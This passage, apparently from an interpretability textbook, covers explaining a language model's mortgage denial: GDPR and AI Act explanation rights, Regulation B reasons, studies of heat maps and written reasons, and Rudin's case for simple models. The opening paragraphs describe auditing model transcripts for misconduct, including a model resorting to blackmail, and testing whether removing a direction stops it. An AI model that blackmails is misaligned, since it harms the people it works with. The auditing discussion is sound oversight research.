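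Long transcripts also make chance findings more likely. With 600 tokens, 20 layers and the top ten words at each layer for each token, the auditor has 120,000 words to look through. If one in 10,000 looks suspicious by chance, the auditor will find 12 such words.

When misconduct is rare, even a fairly accurate warning sign can be wrong most of the time. Suppose 10 of 1,000 transcripts involve misconduct, and a suspicious word appears in 90% of those and 10% of the others. An auditor who flagged every transcript containing the word would flag 9 correctly and 99 incorrectly, so only about 8% of the flags would be right.

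To check an alarm, the auditor can count how often the same word appears in ordinary transcripts on the same subject. A word that appears before the topic comes up in the text is more informative than one that appears after. The auditor can then remove the word's direction, let the model continue several times, and repeat the test with an unrelated direction as a control. If the blackmail continues as often as before, the reading hasn't explained it. If it stops, the auditor still has to check that the model changed its actions and didn't just avoid the word.

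## Reporting the explanation to the people who must use it

After testing an explanation of the mortgage denial, the analyst has to put it into words for people who didn't run the tests. The applicant may want to change something and reapply, or to challenge the decision. A court may want to know whether the lender told the truth about the decision. Neither a table of lens readings nor a token map, which colours each word of the application by its attribution score, is a good explanation by itself, partly for legal reasons.

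### What European law requires

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and significantly affect a person, such as an automatic refusal of credit. Where it allows such decisions, it usually gives the person the right to ask for human review, state their view and contest the result. Article 15(1)(h) entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

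The Court of Justice of the European Union interpreted that phrase in February 2025, in a case about Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of Dun & Bradstreet's automated credit assessment. According to the Austrian court that referred the case, the information the customer later received showed very good credit, even though the profiling had classed the customer as not creditworthy.

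The Court held that the customer has a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied", in a concise and intelligible form. A complex formula doesn't meet this standard, and neither does a detailed description of every step. The word "actually" makes faithfulness a legal requirement, so a clear and convincing account of some other procedure would not be enough. A faithful explanation can still fall short if it isn't concise and intelligible.

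A table of lens readings comes close to the step-by-step description that the Court rejected, and it doesn't connect the verdict to the applicant's data. A token map does better because it points to the data that may have mattered, but the applicant can't learn from a credit of 1.3 on "47" how the lender used the debt ratio. *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on the judgment, suggests it could be appropriate to tell people how far different data would have changed the result, which is what field replacement measures.

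A lender can't avoid the duty just by calling its model a trade secret. It has to give the disputed information to the supervisory authority or court, which then weighs the interests on both sides.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation when an organisation bases a significant decision on the output of certain high-risk systems. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes assessing people's creditworthiness and triaging emergency patients. The organisation must explain the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. Tested token credits could help identify those elements, but no token map or lens reading shows whether a loan officer reviewed the model's answer or simply accepted it.

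It is less clear when Article 86 starts to apply. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) that an amending law had moved the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 for listed uses such as credit, and to August 2028 for others. Article 86 is in a different chapter from most of those duties but depends on the same high-risk category, so it is debatable whether a credit applicant can rely on it before December 2027. The GDPR right applies in the meantime.

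### What a US lender has to tell the applicant

In the United States, Regulation B requires a lender that refuses credit to give the applicant the specific principal reasons, or to tell the applicant how to request them. "You did not reach the required score" is not specific enough. Under the official commentary, the lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, and listing more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant. The reasons must be the real ones, even if their connection with creditworthiness isn't obvious. If a loan's identification number helped cause a refusal, which the experiment by Azime and colleagues suggests could happen, the lender would have to disclose that.

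The commentary accepts several ways of selecting reasons from a scoring system. A lender can compare the applicant, factor by factor, with people who scored at or just above the pass mark, or with all applicants. This is the choice of baseline from the earlier sections, and it can change the answer. Suppose a scorecard awards these points, where more is better:

| Factor | This applicant | Average just above the pass mark | Average of all applicants |
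|---|---|---|---|
| Debt-to-income ratio | 10 | 14 | 25 |
| Loan-to-value ratio | 12 | 18 | 20 |

Compared with people who barely passed, the applicant loses 4 points on debt and 6 on loan-to-value, so loan-to-value is listed first. Compared with all applicants, the applicant loses 15 points on debt and 8 on loan-to-value, so debt is listed first. Both lists are accurate, but the lender should choose the baseline before seeing which reasons it produces.

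A token map can help a lender select the reasons for a denial, but it doesn't state them as the regulation's sample form does with phrases like "Excessive obligations in relation to income". A lens reading can't supply a reason, because "the model favoured denial from layer 18" isn't a fact about the applicant.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau issued circulars in 2022 and 2023 explaining that lenders must give specific and accurate reasons even when they use complex algorithms. The bureau withdrew dozens of other guidance documents in May 2025, so a lender should check the status of these circulars before citing them. The duty comes from the regulation, so it doesn't depend on the circulars.

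### Heat maps and clinical judgement

An explanation that satisfies the law may still not help anyone catch a mistake. In the best-known test of this, *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour et al., 2023), 457 US hospital clinicians reviewed written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays. They judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease were, sometimes with a model's help. Some of the models were deliberately biased, for example towards diagnosing pneumonia in older patients. Half of the clinicians also saw heat maps of the image areas behind the model's predictions.

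Without a model, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The table shows the change in percentage points:

| Model | Prediction only | Prediction and heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The heat maps, which should have exposed the biased models, recovered only about 2 of the 11 lost points, a difference that could easily be chance. The result may not transfer fully to text, because a highlighted surname on a loan application is easier to recognise as a problem than a bright patch on an X-ray. But a loan officer would have no such warning if the highlighted word looked innocent and stood in for ethnicity, such as the name of a county.

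The maps themselves can also be inaccurate. *Benchmarking Saliency Methods for Chest X-ray Interpretation* (Saporta et al., 2022) compared heat maps from seven methods against outlines drawn by radiologists. All seven methods located disease significantly worse than a separate group of human experts did, and the best method fell furthest behind on small or irregularly shaped findings. When a map misses the diseased area, this test can't show whether the method is poor or the model relied on another part of the image.

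Both studies concern image models that are now several years old, so they are better evidence about how people read explanations than about current models.

### Written reasons instead of credits

Clinicians may find sentences more useful than an attribution map. In *TRIAGE*, Jang, Chu and colleagues (2026) trained a language model with 4 billion parameters to predict death or sepsis in intensive-care patients. For each patient, the model writes the evidence for one outcome, then for the other, and answers 0 or 1 without first stating a verdict. The probability of the answer token is the risk score.

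They chose this format because ordinary reasoning made the scores uninformative. When gpt-oss-120b reasoned before answering, it gave its preferred answer a probability of at least 0.9998 for every one of 3,228 patients. In 71.7% of cases, its reasoning ended in an explicit verdict, which the answer then repeated. A lender that uses a reasoning model should therefore not report such a probability as a sign of how clear-cut a refusal was, because it may mean only that the model copied its own conclusion.

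Clinicians rated the two-sided reasons as correct as the one-sided ones and 0.62 points more helpful. A report on a refused loan could likewise list the facts that favoured approval as well as those that counted against it.

Jang and colleagues also compared their written reasons with integrated gradients in two case studies that two clinicians reviewed, and the written reasons made more medical sense. Integrated gradients marked a perfect consciousness score as a bad sign for a patient who survived, and a very high white-cell count as a good sign for one who died.

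The written reasons were not necessarily more faithful than the credits. The researchers applied integrated gradients to STraTS, a different model that writes no text, and used GPT-5.1 to interpret the credits. The odd signs may be errors of the method, or STraTS may have used those measurements in an odd way, in which case the credits were the more valuable warning. The model that wrote the reasons was likely to make them sound sensible whatever it computed, because its training examples came from strong language models told to find evidence for each outcome.

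The researchers tested faithfulness separately. For 1,000 patients, they erased the measurements the model had cited for its predicted outcome and ran it again. With all of them erased, the new predictions matched the original ones less often than chance, while erasing the same number of random measurements changed little. The cited measurements clearly mattered, but any competent list of alarming measurements would probably affect the predictions more than a random one. A fairer control would be a list written by another model, as in Mayne and colleagues' study of explanations.

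### Letting people try the tools themselves

A lender could let people explore the model instead of giving them a finished explanation. PatchLens, a browser tool by Lincroft and colleagues, shows logit lens readings as a grid of words and lets users patch a vector by dragging one cell onto another. Its designers randomly assigned 61 people without an AI background to PatchLens or to Transformer Explainer, an interactive guide to how language models work. Afterwards, the participants answered 13 questions about language models.

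| Result | PatchLens (32 people) | Transformer Explainer (29 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, out of 13 | 7.44 | 8.66 |
| Wrote at least one prompt from scratch | 21 | 1 |
| Median mental demand, out of 10 | 7 | 8 |
| Topics where self-rating exceeded accuracy, out of 9 | 6 | 1 |

The difference in correct answers is inconclusive, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.78 fewer for PatchLens users to 0.34 more. The Transformer Explainer group also started out more interested in learning about AI. PatchLens clearly encouraged people to experiment, but there is no sign that it taught them more than Transformer Explainer did, and its users tended to overrate their understanding.

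The researchers didn't test that last pattern statistically, but if it holds, an applicant who has dragged a few cells around may feel able to explain the refusal without being able to. The study also tested general knowledge about language models, not whether anyone could use a reading to contest a decision. Lincroft and colleagues cite research in which a short lesson on how a chatbot works and where it fails did not stop people from accepting its wrong recommendations, and made them ignore more of its correct ones.

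In the workshop with philosophy students mentioned earlier, several participants trusted the logit lens because of the people running the session, not because of anything in the readings. Applicants and judges may likewise trust an explanation because a confident expert presents it. The PatchLens designers concluded that each limit should appear beside the result it qualifies, because readers won't connect the result with a warning somewhere else. On a loan report, "this doesn't rule out a small effect of the name" belongs next to the credit assigned to the name rather than in a closing list of caveats.

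### The case for a simpler model

So far the lender has accepted an opaque model and tried to explain it. Rudin (2019) rejects this approach in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*. An explanation that matched the opaque model everywhere could replace it, and any simpler explanation must be wrong somewhere. If an explanation agrees with the model for 90% of applicants, an applicant can't easily tell whether they are among the other 10%.

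Rudin also says that simple models don't have to be less accurate. On tabular data with meaningful columns, many models usually perform about equally well, and she argues that some of them are likely to be simple. Her best-known example is a short list of rules using age and criminal history, which predicts rearrest about as well as COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts have used.

The mortgage application suits her argument well. Its financial facts fit in a table, and in the loan study by Azime and colleagues, no language model beat a logistic regression in the default format. A lender could use a formula such as

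margin = 0.08 × (debt ratio − 36) + 0.04 × (loan-to-value − 80) − 0.01 × (credit score − 700)

For this applicant, the terms are 0.88, 0.44 and 0.32, so the margin is 1.64 and the lender refuses. With the other facts unchanged, the debt ratio would have to fall by 1.64 / 0.08 = 20.5 points, to 26.5%, to reach the threshold. This explanation is the calculation itself, so nobody has to test whether it is faithful. The name isn't in the formula, so it can't have a direct effect, though the other facts may still correlate with ethnicity.

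The best reply to Rudin is that some decisions depend on text that a simple formula can't use directly, such as a triage note or a letter about a past illness that a lender may want to consider. A language model could extract a table from the text for the formula, but the extraction is then opaque. If the model records "has not defaulted" as a default, the explanation will show exactly how the formula led to a refusal, but the refusal will rest on a false fact. Extracting a table is still an improvement, because a person can check it against the letter.

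Her argument about unfaithful explanations is also weaker against narrow claims, because it applies to explanations that try to imitate a whole model. The claim "The model approves this file when the debt ratio is 30%" doesn't imitate anything, and we can confirm it by running the model once more.

A simple model doesn't guarantee good human judgement either. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues asked people to predict apartment prices with help from a model. People who saw a model with few inputs and visible workings were better at predicting its output, but they didn't make better use of its advice. Seeing the workings also made them worse at correcting the model's large mistakes, apparently because they had too much to look at.

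For this mortgage, Rudin's position seems right to me as a default, so the lender should have to show what the language model adds. That position is much harder to apply to the hospital's notes.

### Building interpretability into a language model

Madsen and colleagues try to extend the idea of interpretable design to text. Their model, Steerling-8B, has an extra layer of "concepts" just before the unembedding matrix. They labelled the training text with more than 33,000 concepts and trained the model to use them. The logit of any token is then an exact sum:

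logit = sum of the concepts' contributions + remainder

They call an attribution faithful if it meets two conditions. *Agreement* means that the credits predict what an intervention does, within a stated tolerance:

|observed change in the logit − predicted change| ≤ tolerance

If "debt burden" has a credit of 0.9 and the tolerance is 0.1, removing that concept must lower the logit by 0.8 to 1.0. *Validity* means that the model was trained to handle the altered state. Steerling-8B was trained to fill in masked tokens, so replacing "47" with a mask gives it a kind of input it handled in training.

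This is more precise than asking whether an explanation "matches the computation", because it specifies the interventions and the permitted error. They add that a model counts as inherently interpretable only if the concepts are part of the computation, have accurate labels, and together account for a stated share of the output.

These conditions solve only some of the problems in earlier sections. A familiar mask isn't necessarily neutral. As with conditional replacement, "47" would get too little credit if the model could infer it from the rest of the file. The concepts also include many unlabelled ones that the model learned by itself. The layer accounts for about 88% of the output after the second stage of training, but this figure seems to include the unlabelled concepts. An applicant could learn that much of the refusal came from a concept identified only by a number.

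A concept can carry more information than its label suggests. Madsen and colleagues describe a "sports" concept that also carries information about gender. In lending, a concept labelled "financial risk" could carry information about ethnicity, and its credit would still predict the effect of removing it. Madsen and colleagues also state that they don't claim the whole model is understandable. The layers that turn an application into concepts remain as opaque as in any other language model.

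The accuracy figures are mixed. The table shows average scores on general tests, next to open models of similar size:

| Version | Steerling-8B | Range of other models | Average of other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before instruction training | 51.6 | 48.2 to 67.3 | 57.8 |
| After instruction training | 33.6 | 27.9 to 55.4 | 45.4 |

Steerling-8B scores about 11% below the average before instruction training and 26% below it afterwards. The paper's term "competitive" fits the first figure better than the second. These gaps don't show how much performance is lost to interpretability, because the other base models used 2 to 16 times as much computing power, and the team traced some early losses to masking too much of the text during training. In smaller experiments, adding the concept layer reduced performance only slightly, and the reduction didn't grow with scale. None of these tests involved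 credit decisions, so a lender would still have to compare the model with a simple formula on its own data.

### A record of one decision

Someone else should be able to repeat the analysis, whatever model the lender uses. Providers update models, and a small change to the prompt can shift the margin, so the analyst should save the following at the time of the decision. The values continue the invented mortgage example.

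| Entry | Value for this application |
|---|---|
| Model | Exact weights file, software versions and settings |
| Input | The complete text sent to the model, including the instruction |
| Output | "Deny" 0.77, "approve" 0.21 |
| Target and contrast | Margin of "deny" over "approve", 1.3 |
| Method | Exact Shapley values for four fields, 16 runs |
| Baseline | A neutral applicant whom the model approves, margin −0.9 |
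| Credits | Debt ratio 1.3, loan-to-value 0.7, credit score 0.3, name −0.1 |
| Human role | Whether anyone reviewed the answer, and what they could change |

The record should also include the neutral applicant's four values and any analyses the analyst tried and abandoned. Otherwise, the lender could run five methods and keep only the one that gives the most convenient reasons.

The checks need their own entries, including those that failed:

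| Check | Result | Verdict on the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Set the debt ratio to 30% | Margin −0.6, approved | Supports an effect large enough to reverse the refusal |
| Set the debt ratio to 45% | Margin 1.1, still denied | A small reduction isn't enough |
| Set only the loan-to-value ratio to its neutral value | Margin 0.3, still denied | This change alone isn't enough |
| Delete the name | Margin 1.1; irrelevant edits move it by up to 0.3 | Inconclusive |
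| Patch the whole layer 18 vector into an approved run | Recovery 0.8 | The vector carried most of the difference |
| Patch only the part along "deny" minus "approve" | Recovery 0.1 | Doesn't confirm the lens reading |

### One overstated sentence and its correction

An analyst in a hurry might summarise this record as follows:

> The model refused the loan because it detected at layer 18 that the applicant's debt was too high, and the applicant's name did not affect the decision.

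The record contradicts or fails to support nearly all of this. The lens put "deny" ahead from layer 18, but the part of the vector that the lens decodes as "deny" had little effect by itself. "Recognised" implies that the model made a judgement, which no test examined. "Because" suggests that the debt ratio was the only cause, although the loan-to-value ratio also has a sizeable credit. The test of the name was inconclusive, so it can't support "no part".

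The strongest sentence that the evidence permits is longer and less dramatic:

> With the rest of the application unchanged, the model approved the loan at a debt-to-income ratio of 30% but still refused it at 45%. We could not determine from our tests whether the applicant's name had a small effect.

The lender can tell the applicant that the principal reason was excessive obligations in relation to income, and add the two tested ratios. Running the model a few more times with ratios between 30% and 45% would show roughly where the answer changes, which is more useful to someone deciding how much debt to repay. The lender shouldn't present that figure as a promise of approval, because it holds only for this version of the model and this file. A new application with less debt may also have a different credit score.
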